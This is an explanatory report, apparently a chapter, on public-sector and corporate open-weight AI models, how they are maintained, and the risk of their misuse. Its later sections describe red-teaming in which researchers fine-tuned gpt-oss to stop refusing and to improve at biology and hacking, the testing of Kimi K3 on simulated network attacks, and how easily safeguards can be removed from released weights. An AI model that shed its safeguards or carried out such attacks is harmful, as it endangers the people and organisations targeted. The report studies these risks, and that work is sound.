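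### Uses and later versions

When NASA and IBM released the first Prithvi, they were not sure what anyone would do with it. According to NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026), one group wrote unexpectedly to say it had used the model to predict where locusts would breed in parts of Africa, a problem it had failed to solve before. By May 2025, people had downloaded the two geospatial versions between 50,000 and 60,000 times. Rahul Ramachandran, who leads the work at NASA, took this as a sign of extensive use, but the agency finds it hard to know who is using the models or for what.

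A few uses of Prithvi are well documented. NASA reported in May 2026 that researchers in South Australia had compressed the model and run it on a satellite and on the International Space Station, where they tested it on floods and clouds. A satellite has little bandwidth for new software, but operators can give Prithvi another task by sending up only a small decoder. Andrew Du, the lead researcher, said he would have had to train his own model if Prithvi had been closed. *Predicting Viticulture Potential through an Ensemble of U-Net and a Geospatial Foundation* (2026) combines Prithvi with a U-Net to estimate where vineyards might do well. IBM itself uses Prithvi to measure forests in Kenya.

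The original partners have kept releasing models. NASA, IBM and the Jülich centre announced the global version of Prithvi in December 2024. A model for weather and climate is also available, and one of the Sun, called Surya, followed in August 2025. In September 2026, NASA (2026) and IBM (2026) released a model trained on observations of the Moon. IBM has also issued "small" and "tiny" versions of Prithvi for less powerful computers. TerraMind now has more than 10,000 downloads a week, according to IBM Research's *Leading the way in open Earth observation AI*.

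Prithvi resembles GRASS in its Army years because the organisations that built it still pay for it, teach people to use it and release new versions. Nobody yet knows whether outsiders would, or could, take over if NASA and IBM stopped.

### Whether NASA had to publish

NASA's view in 1990 was that software was not a record. Its *Scientific Information Policy for the Science Mission Directorate* (2022), however, requires researchers to release scientific software as open source by the time they publish a peer-reviewed paper that relies on it. If there is no paper, they must release useful software at the end of the award, as far as practicable. The policy took effect in December 2022, a month before work began on Prithvi, which the directorate funds.

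Whether NASA's policy covers weights is less clear. It defines software as computer programs and does not mention weights, though it lists machine learning among the software to release. Researchers must also publish the data needed to validate a paper's conclusions. According to NASA's FAQ on the policy, *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)*, updated in March 2026, this includes the data used to train AI models. Weights probably count as either software or data, since nobody can check the landslide figures directly without the model that produced them.

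IBM worked with NASA under a Space Act Agreement, a flexible contract that lets the agency cooperate with companies, and trained the first version on its own supercomputer. Section 105 does not remove copyright from IBM's contributions. Under NASA's policy, existing contractual obligations take precedence, and the directorate "should" encourage outside partners to adopt open software policies. The policy uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements.

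NASA therefore probably had a duty to publish much of its own work on Prithvi, but it seems to have wanted to publish anyway. Its 2023 announcement attributed the openness to "guidelines and principles", and managers on both sides have described it as a way to get help from outsiders and speed up science. NASA had also written the rule itself. Because the partners were willing, Prithvi's release cannot show how an unwilling developer would respond to a mandate.

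The policy does not require researchers to maintain their software, document it or answer questions about it after release. NASA explains that it wanted to limit the burden on researchers and that the programs vary too much for one rule. NASA's *Open-Source Science Guidance* (2025) adds that some programs serve a single purpose and would not benefit from further work. Prithvi has had much more support than the policy requires.

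NASA says it currently gives priority to helping researchers comply with its requirements "rather than consequences for non-compliance". Researchers can include reasonable compliance costs in their budgets, and officials can waive the requirements if complying would be an undue burden. NASA has also responded to a complaint that civil servants who wanted to put research code online could wait months or years for permission. It changed its release rules in June 2023, partly to speed this up.

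### Weights in a federal memorandum

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, an April 2025 memorandum known as M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to share custom-developed code "including models and model weights" with one another. Unlike the SHARE IT Act and the Federal Source Code Policy, the memorandum mentions weights by name. The requirement applies to AI applications in active use, whether the agency built them or paid someone else to.

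The duty to the public is weaker. "Where practicable", agencies must "release and maintain AI code as open source software in a public repository". If "code" has the same meaning here as in the duty to share within government, it includes weights. But the sentence between these two duties lists "AI code, models, and data" separately, which suggests that an agency could publish its code and keep its weights. Neither FOIA nor NASA's policy requires agencies to "maintain" what they release. An agency that followed this requirement would have to pay for repairs as well as publication.

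Four exceptions apply to both duties. An agency may withhold code if a law or regulation restricts sharing it, including export controls and rules on classified information. It may also withhold code if sharing it would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidential government information, privacy, or the rights or safety of the public. The third exception covers code that a contract prevents the agency from releasing, and the fourth covers risks to the agency's own mission, operations or systems.

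The models that agencies have most reason to customise may often be the hardest to publish. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a language model to sort applications for disability benefits and uses it every day. Other agencies could expect to receive the weights, but the public might not, because a model trained on applicants' files might repeat details from them. The memorandum warns agencies about models that reveal their training data.

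Much government AI falls outside the memorandum. It excludes national security systems, and it excludes research that uses AI unless the aim is to develop a particular application for an agency. Prithvi would probably be exempt because it is a general research model. The underlying definition of an agency also excludes government-owned, contractor-run laboratories such as Sandia, the home of CLERVER.

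Compliance is hard to judge because there appears to be no public count of model weights released as a result of the memorandum. Agencies must inventory their uses of AI every year, a requirement for which the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still relies on M-25-21, but these inventories do not establish how many models an agency has published. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a member of the public cannot go to court over noncompliance as Gilmore did under FOIA.

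### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is a language model, so it is closer than Prithvi to what people usually mean by frontier AI. It was released in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). The developers also published the training code and the means of reconstructing the training data, all under a permissive licence, which is far more than Meta released with Llama. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. The centre supported the project with a grant on its Alps supercomputer, according to the acknowledgements in *Apertus* (2025).

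The release of Apertus appears to have been voluntary. There is no sign that a law required it, and openness was one of the project's aims, along with respect for the owners of training data and good coverage of the world's languages. Apertus was also some distance from the frontier. Its larger version has about a tenth as many parameters as DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could already download. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the developers were not trying to build the world's most capable model.

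### South Korea's contest

In August 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five groups of companies to develop models from scratch that could compete internationally, and offered them processors and other help. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research led the groups. The ministry noted that the teams had "proposed" open-source policies under which other companies could use the models commercially (*5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, The Korea Times, 2025).

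That wording suggests that openness helped a team win support. It is unclear from public accounts whether the ministry then made openness a binding condition, which would bring the programme closer to a mandate. Digital Today reports that Upstage, one of the teams, put Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on Hugging Face with a technical report. The project had produced seven new open-source models by February 2026, according to a Korean research institute cited in Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Has the Highest Share of Open-Source AI Models*.

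One later release was more restricted. In August 2026 Edaily reported that Motif, which was not among the original five companies, had published a test version of a 314-billion-parameter model but barred commercial use. Motif called this "a temporary condition related to the Sovereign AI project" and planned to lift it in the final release. If that explanation is right, the public programme temporarily led to a tighter licence. The effect of a mandate would also depend on its wording, because a duty to publish weights need not include permission to use them commercially.

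The ministry has been stricter about where weights come from. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI from the contest. Naver had used open-source components for processing video and audio, and the ministry ruled that Naver had not trained with newly initialised weights. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said a team could start from an existing open model only if it completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with data it had obtained itself, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

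The ministry penalises contestants for using anyone else's weights because it wants South Korea to be able to train such models without depending on foreign ones, and a team that borrows weights has not shown that it can. But the rule fits poorly with a policy of open release, under which the contestants give away their own weights. It discourages the kind of reuse that helped the team behind MOSS, who saved time by using other people's code.

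LG came first in that round. Its model, K-EXAONE, led on 10 of the 13 tests and scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to The Korea Times (2026). That score ranked it first in South Korea and seventh in the world among open-weight models. At the ministry's briefing, officials faced questions about the gap between Korean models and those of global technology companies, and they planned another call for teams to fill the vacant place, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to*.

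The teams seem to have improved quickly. By September, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, considered one of the contestants the best open-source model from outside China, but reported that the contest had eliminated it. A contest is a good way to find a strong team, but a poor way to maintain the models that lose. People who have downloaded the eliminated model can keep it, but its developer can no longer count on the programme's support for the next version.

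### How close these releases came to the frontier

None of these models was at the general frontier when its weights came out. Prithvi was among the best models in a narrow field. Its larger version has 600 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the larger Apertus. A modest pre-training run for a general-purpose model today, with 10,000 chips running for four weeks, would use 6.7 million chip-hours, more than a hundred times as many as Prithvi's training took.

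The difference in possible harm matters more than the difference in cost. A model that outlines floods is almost useless for planning a fraud or a cyberattack, so NASA could publish it without much worry. Its good record is evidence that people can spread public weights and find unexpected uses for them, much as they did with GRASS, but it is very little evidence about misuse. K-EXAONE is more relevant because it is a general model, but six open-weight models already ranked above it in January 2026. Anyone looking for the most capable model to misuse had better options, so releasing it probably added little risk. The Korean model that Kan and colleagues rated best outside China came closer to the frontier, but Chinese open models and the leading closed American models were still ahead of it.

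If a US agency trained a frontier model, current rules probably would not require it to publish the weights. NASA's policy exempts software restricted by export controls or security concerns, and M-25-21 lets agencies withhold code when there is a risk to national security or public safety. A frontier model could plausibly qualify for either exemption. Under the memorandum, the agency that trained the model would also decide whether the exemption applied.

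## Who maintains an open-weight model

Someone who downloaded Llama 2 in 2023 can still run the same model today, regardless of what has happened to the team that trained it. Users of a closed model can lose access when its provider shuts it down. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About a third of these used at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026, so nobody can repeat that part of the work through an official service.

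Publishing the weights is almost enough to solve this problem, but it does not correct the model's mistakes or teach it about events after its training. Both are much harder to do with weights than with source code.

### Correcting a constant and correcting a behaviour

The wrong sign in PROJ's data for the North American plate needed an ordinary software fix. For comparison, suppose an open-weight chatbot sometimes tells people to clear a drain with bleach and vinegar, which together give off chlorine gas.

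A maintainer has to find the cause of a fault, which in PROJ's case was one labelled number. Before looking for the cause, the chatbot's maintainer must establish how often the bad advice appears, since this may depend on how people word the question. If it appears in one answer in 1,000, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37 percent chance of missing it (0.999^1,000 is about 0.37). The advice may come from web pages of household tips in the training data, but outsiders often cannot inspect that data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, those with available training data accounted for 79 percent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025.

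The PROJ maintainer then changes a plus to a minus. The chatbot's maintainer might write several hundred questions about drains and cleaning products, add safe answers, and fine-tune the model on them. A cheap way to do this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the grids of weights in the network, LoRA replaces it with

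W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1 percent as many, and training adjusts only those. But multiplying B by A gives a full-sized grid, so the adapter can alter every weight in W. A repair meant for drains can therefore affect answers about anything else.

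This makes side effects hard to check. PROJ's maintainers can work out which conversions use the North American plate and compare a few test points with known coordinates, but nobody can list the answers that depend on a given weight. The repaired chatbot may refuse to discuss bleach at all, or get worse at Portuguese. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. Even for the original fault, the maintainer would need about 3,000 clean answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that the bad advice now appears less than once in 1,000. That result would hold only for the kinds of question tested.

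Finally, users have to adopt the repair. PROJ numbers its releases, so users can tell whether their copy includes the fix. Models have no common numbering scheme, so *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models*, a 2025 study plan, counts any switch within a model family, such as from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as an update. By the time the chatbot's maintainer publishes a repair, other people may have made compressed or specialised versions of the faulty model, and somebody has to repair or remake each one.

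A company that hosts a closed model can correct it for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Some users have good reason to keep the old version, because they have tested their own products with it and would have to retest them after updating.

### Llama and its successors

Meta launched Llama in February 2023, and outside developers built a great deal on it. Of the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, 15,126 used a model from Meta, mostly Llama. Alibaba's Qwen models were the next most used open-weight models, appearing in 8,788 papers.

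Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. According to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026), Meta had tuned particular versions to score well on prominent tests, reported those scores, and then released different versions to the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit." Independent testers found the public models mediocre. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and published no language models for the next year. It built a new AI group and laid off 600 researchers from its older ones. In April 2026 the new group introduced Muse Spark, a closed model. The change worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

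Those developers would have found it harder to continue Llama themselves than a group at Baylor University found it to continue GRASS after the Army left. Baylor's programmers could read and extend the code, so a modest improvement was enough for a new release. Llama's users had the finished weights but not the training data or the training code. Many adapted Llama 3 to new tasks, but a much better general model would normally have needed a new pre-training run, to which the old weights would have contributed little.

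No group of users appears to have produced a general successor during Meta's year of silence. Researchers kept using the Llama 3 models, and anyone who wanted something newer could switch to Qwen or DeepSeek. Switching is fairly easy because most applications send a model text and receive text back, though developers still have to test the new model. In this respect Llama was more like MOSS, whose users could move to another system, than like PROJ, which other programs could not easily replace.

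Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Unlike Llama, Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The licence on the weights does not determine whether the training code and data are also open.

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta trained Glimmer by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. According to the trade publication Verdict, pre-training used the outputs of Muse Spark, a larger closed model, in the form of logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next word. After "the drain is", the large model might give "blocked" a probability of 60 percent and "clogged" 30 percent. The small model learns to match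 the whole set of probabilities, which contains more information than one correct word. Outsiders could fine-tune Glimmer when it came out, but without Muse Spark's weights they could not repeat this process to make the next version.

That changed on 15 October, when Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes additional safety training for the public version. The same day, the makers of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, published support for fine-tuning it in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). A well-equipped group could now try to distil its own successor to Glimmer, as far as the licence allows. The larger model has Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms", so Meta's two releases in about two months gave users different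 rights.

### The cost of the next version

Volunteers can usually afford to adapt a model. In *MoE²-LoRA* (2026), a study of one type of adapter, a typical training run for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters took two and a half to three hours on eight specialised chips, which would cost less than $50 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Hugging Face estimates that training a basic adapter for Glimmer takes one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Retraining all of Glimmer's weights on example answers takes eight such chips, and doing so by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, usually takes more.

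Training a model from scratch costs much more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, spent about 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, using 1,024 chips, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). That is about 1.4 million chip-hours. The institute later continued one stage of the training for 21 days on 224 chips to make an improved version, Olmo 3.1. *Olmo 3* also cites $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3, a much larger open-weight model, but warns that a single sum based on chip-hours can leave out other development costs.

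Llama 4 Behemoth gives an idea of the cost at a larger scale. Training requires about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, which is a word or part of a word. Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters but used only 288 billion of them for any one token, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to the technical note *Llama 4*. The total is therefore at least

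6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 36 million hours. The table compares these jobs at the same assumed price.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a 30-billion-parameter model | 20–24 | $40–48 |
| Extra training for Olmo 3.1 | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, from start to finish | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
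| Llama 4 Behemoth, pre-training (rough estimate) | 36 million | $72 million |

None of these figures includes salaries, data or the cost of earlier experiments that failed. Meta never released Behemoth to Llama's users, although it said it had used the model to help train the smaller Llama 4 models it released. Some open models are now larger than Behemoth. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Its training cost, however, depends more on how many parameters it uses at a time than on the total.

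Mapping projects run on far less money. The recent federal grant for GRASS averaged about $500,000 a year over three years, and contributors donated much of the other work. That annual amount could have paid for the chips used in two updates like Olmo 3.1, but at that rate it would have taken more than 140 years to pay for the chips used for Behemoth.

Money is one difficulty, and dividing the work among volunteers is another. Seventy people can improve GRASS in their own time, on their own computers, because each can work on a separate patch. A conventional pre-training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so volunteers' spare time does not help much.

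### What outsiders do maintain

Outsiders do a lot of useful work on the parts of a model that need less computing. One of their main contributions is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. At 16 bits per weight, Glimmer's 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes. At four bits they would take up 15, though practical formats need slightly more. Meta tested a 17-gigabyte version on laptops. The compressed model loses some precision but can run on a much cheaper machine.

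Longpre and colleagues traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. In the last year of that period, three organisations that specialise in repackaging models, including LM Studio's community group, accounted for more than 22 percent of downloads of recent models. Their work partly resembles that of the contractor Autometric, which adapted MOSS to new kinds of computer.

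Other groups write programs such as llama.cpp and vLLM, which run the models. Both could run Glimmer on the day it came out. These programs are ordinary source code, so contributors can find a bug, share a patch and test the result much as PROJ's maintainers do. An open-weight model can therefore benefit from years of software maintenance even if its weights never change.

Changes to the weights seem to be a small part of maintaining a model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Laufer and colleagues, which found that work on Hugging Face models was mostly managing data and descriptions, and that changes to weights became relatively less common later in a model's life. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers nearly two million models, found that only 67 percent had a model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well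 it works. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words.

Updates also get lost between websites. Developers often keep training code on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, and finished weights on Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the two for 325 model families with 904 variants. In the most common pattern, found in 39 percent of families, including Llama, activity on the two sites overlapped only partly, and work often continued on one after stopping on the other. In one case, the developer of an Indonesian language model corrected model names and changed the base model in the GitHub code in July and August 2020, but the Hugging Face page did not change until late September, and then received only a few of the updates.

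Ajibode and colleagues compared the timing of changes, so they could not tell whether each correction had reached the other site. A page with no recent changes is also weak evidence of neglect, because a finished model may need no changes for its original purpose. But a user who finds such a page cannot easily tell whether the model is stable or abandoned.

The tools for testing models can also go unmaintained. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined 28 open-source projects for assessing how machine-learning systems cope with altered or hostile inputs, and found five active, 22 inactive and one archived. The typical active project had seven contributors over two years, with one person making nearly half of the changes. A maintainer who wants to check whether fixing a chatbot had side effects may therefore have to get the testing software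 working first.

### Open data, merging and cheaper training

Olmo's developers publish their training data and code as well as the weights, which addresses the weakest point in the comparison with PROJ. If an Olmo model recommended bleach and vinegar, anyone could search the data for pages that give this advice. A match would not prove that those pages caused the fault, but it would give the maintainer somewhere to start. Outsiders could also continue the training, as the institute did for Olmo 3.1, or retrain the model from scratch without the suspect pages. Retraining from scratch would still cost millions of dollars, so they would probably fine-tune the model instead. Olmo has depended on a research institute with its own staff and access to a large cluster, so it is not a volunteer project like PROJ in its early years.

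Developers can combine separate improvements to a model by merging. In the simplest version, a developer averages the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same model, so a weight that is 0.50 in one copy and 0.54 in the other becomes 0.52. One group could improve a model's Portuguese while another improves its chemistry, and they could then try to combine the results without a large computer. This is the closest equivalent to combining software patches, but the average may lose part of either improvement, so somebody has to test it. Merged models had only 1.3 percent of downloads in 2025 among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail.

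Better chips and methods also keep reducing the cost of training a model to any fixed standard. If the cost of matching Olmo 3 fell by 90 percent, the chips would cost less than $300,000, which a grant like the one for GRASS could cover. A university or a group of sponsors could then replace an ageing model that was good enough for their purpose. They still couldn't keep pace with frontier companies, which benefit from the same savings and can spend them on larger models. That may not matter to a hospital that needs a model to sort letters, but it probably will to a programmer who chose Llama because it was nearly as good as the best closed models.

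### When developers stop releasing

Most users of open weights therefore still depend on a few developers for each new generation of models, and those developers may stop for commercial reasons. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that some have had trouble raising capital because investors see less profit in a model whose weights are free. Hedlin also notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, which makes their users vulnerable to a change of policy in one country. CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, reported in its October 2026 commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that Beijing had announced draft export controls that signalled a possible shift away from its long support for open weights.

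Such a change would affect many governments. An index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China includes 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models. Nineteen adapt an existing open-weight model, 17 train their own from scratch and four do both, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. If their suppliers stopped publishing, the 23 projects that use someone else's model could keep fine-tuning the weights they have. To get a better base model, they would have to find another supplier or pay to train one themselves. Meta's return gives them one more supplier, although Meta has stopped publishing once before.

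## Misuse and repair after weights are released

The software flaw that Doug Mackey found in VistA left hospitals exposed until somebody corrected the code. Released software or model weights can also do harm while working as intended. Someone who writes malware with an open-weight model is not exploiting a bug in the model and has no reason to install a corrected version.

The mapping programs mostly raised problems of the first kind. A memory fault in GDAL endangers the people who run it, but a Mercator projection is of very little use to a criminal. The maps themselves raised more concern about misuse, and the US government had to decide quickly how dangerous they were.

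### The maps that agencies withdrew

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several federal agencies took maps and other geographic data off their websites, fearing that terrorists would use them. Officials made these decisions under time pressure and with little guidance, according to RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency then commissioned RAND to find out whether such data helped attackers. Its partner in the study was the Geological Survey, which had published PROJ. RAND published the results in 2004 as *Mapping the Risks*.

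The researchers imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and monuments, and worked out what an attacker would need to know for each. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programs and offices that published geographic data. From that data they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain something sensitive about an important site. For comparison, they examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and counties.

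RAND counted a dataset as significant only if it would help someone choose a target or plan an attack (useful) and was not readily available elsewhere, whether from another map, a textbook or a visit to the site (unique). Fewer than 6 percent of the datasets (at most 37) seemed useful, and fewer than 1 percent (at most six) seemed both useful and unique. None was essential to an attack. Since the researchers had picked the most worrying datasets, these shares were presumably lower among all federal map data.

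Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) explain in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* that attackers can generally find a target's location easily, but have much more trouble learning about its internal layout and current security, which public maps seldom show. One of the study's cases was Houchin, an offshore platform near Santa Barbara, California. A federal agency's website showed the platform's location, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map. Taking down the federal map would have left an attacker with at least those two.

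For the few datasets that passed both tests, RAND advised officials to weigh the gain in security from restricting access against what the public would lose. Boaters need accurate charts, and people who live near a gas pipeline need to know where it runs.

*Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security* (Moulton, 2004) overstates the evidence when it treats the RAND study as proof that the removals had been "unnecessary and unproductive". By the time RAND reported, the few datasets it judged both useful and unique were already offline or behind passwords, so the agencies had restricted the ones that mattered, whatever else they removed. RAND also declined to conclude that public data gave attackers no special benefit. It had not had time to study what someone could learn by combining datasets, which is what a GIS is for.

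### The same test for weights

RAND's uniqueness test is the marginal-risk test now applied to AI models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. RAND could compare a map with other maps, but the alternative to an open-weight model might be another open model, a closed model with safeguards, a search engine or a hired expert. A release that adds a lot of risk compared with one of these may add none compared with another.

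RAND could judge each dataset by looking at it because a map stays as its publisher drew it, but people can retrain a model after they download it. A developer that tests only the version it is about to publish may therefore learn little about the versions attackers will use.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to deal with this before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach what it calls High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

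*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They made the model stop refusing dangerous requests, with little loss of general ability, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release either version.

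The biology version improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. The researchers compared it with o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge that seldom appears in print, but lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 overall and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 using a web browser. It answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

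Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The researchers used 264 exercises from hacking competitions, but the model's improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker working on a private copy of a program might accept that many failures, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

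OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's risk relative to other open models, because the researchers had retrained gpt-oss for misuse but not the others. But they also listed reasons a real attacker might get further than they did. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks.

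Zhang finds the same results less comforting. The best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one biology test, and OpenAI had accepted that gpt-oss might add some new biological capability. More broadly, Zhang complains that developers often describe the imagined attacker vaguely, though OpenAI was fairly specific. Its attacker had far more skill and money than a novice, so the result is reasonable evidence about novices but weaker evidence about a government laboratory.

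Bengio and colleagues' warning about a series of releases applies here too. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than three points above the best open model. Ten successive releases could each pass and together raise the score by 30 points. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.

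### Kimi K3

Less than a year later, government testers found that an open-weight model could sometimes complete a simulated attack by itself. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

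The testers also had K3 try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the leading models did so with an average of 20 of the flaws.

K3 therefore added little compared with the best closed model, but it was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, which had reached only step 11 on average. The open baseline seems fairer for judging criminal use, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2's safeguards were also weak in biology, where CAISI (2026) found that it blocked fewer sensitive questions than the American models in its comparison.

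The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and had already given it initial access. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for hacking, but UK AISI and CAISI reported no attempt to do the same with K3, so these results may not show the worst that an attacker could do with it.

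### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using programs originally written for authorised security testing, which let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

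The NCSC attributed the low cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers sell illicit API access to models, so attackers who use them do not need open weights. Martin gives no figures for how many attacks used each, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from open weights.

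The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools let them do nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. It thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also described the attacks as "noisy", meaning easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

By RAND's standard of uniqueness, this would add almost no risk, yet attacks increased. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. An attacker who can cheaply try every known weakness against thousands of organisations will get into some of them without knowing anything new. A test of marginal risk therefore has to measure price and scale as well as capability. OpenAI's tests mainly measured gpt-oss's capabilities, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the risk might also depend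 on other things, such as how easy a model is to run.

The evidence is still very recent. Three weeks before the announcement, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

### Why a release cannot be undone

The agencies could at least take their own maps offline in 2001. A developer that releases a model's weights can delete the original file but not the copies people have downloaded, and it cannot see who is using those copies or for what. A company that runs a closed model can shut down an abuser's account. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign that was using its model. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible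 risk of misuse."

Safeguards are also easy to remove, because a model's refusals depend on the same weights that anyone can now fine-tune. Tse and colleagues point out that only one person needs to remove them, because everyone else can download the altered copy. Closed services also use separate programs to screen requests and answers, but someone who runs a model privately can leave these out, along with the hidden marks that identify text or pictures as AI-generated.

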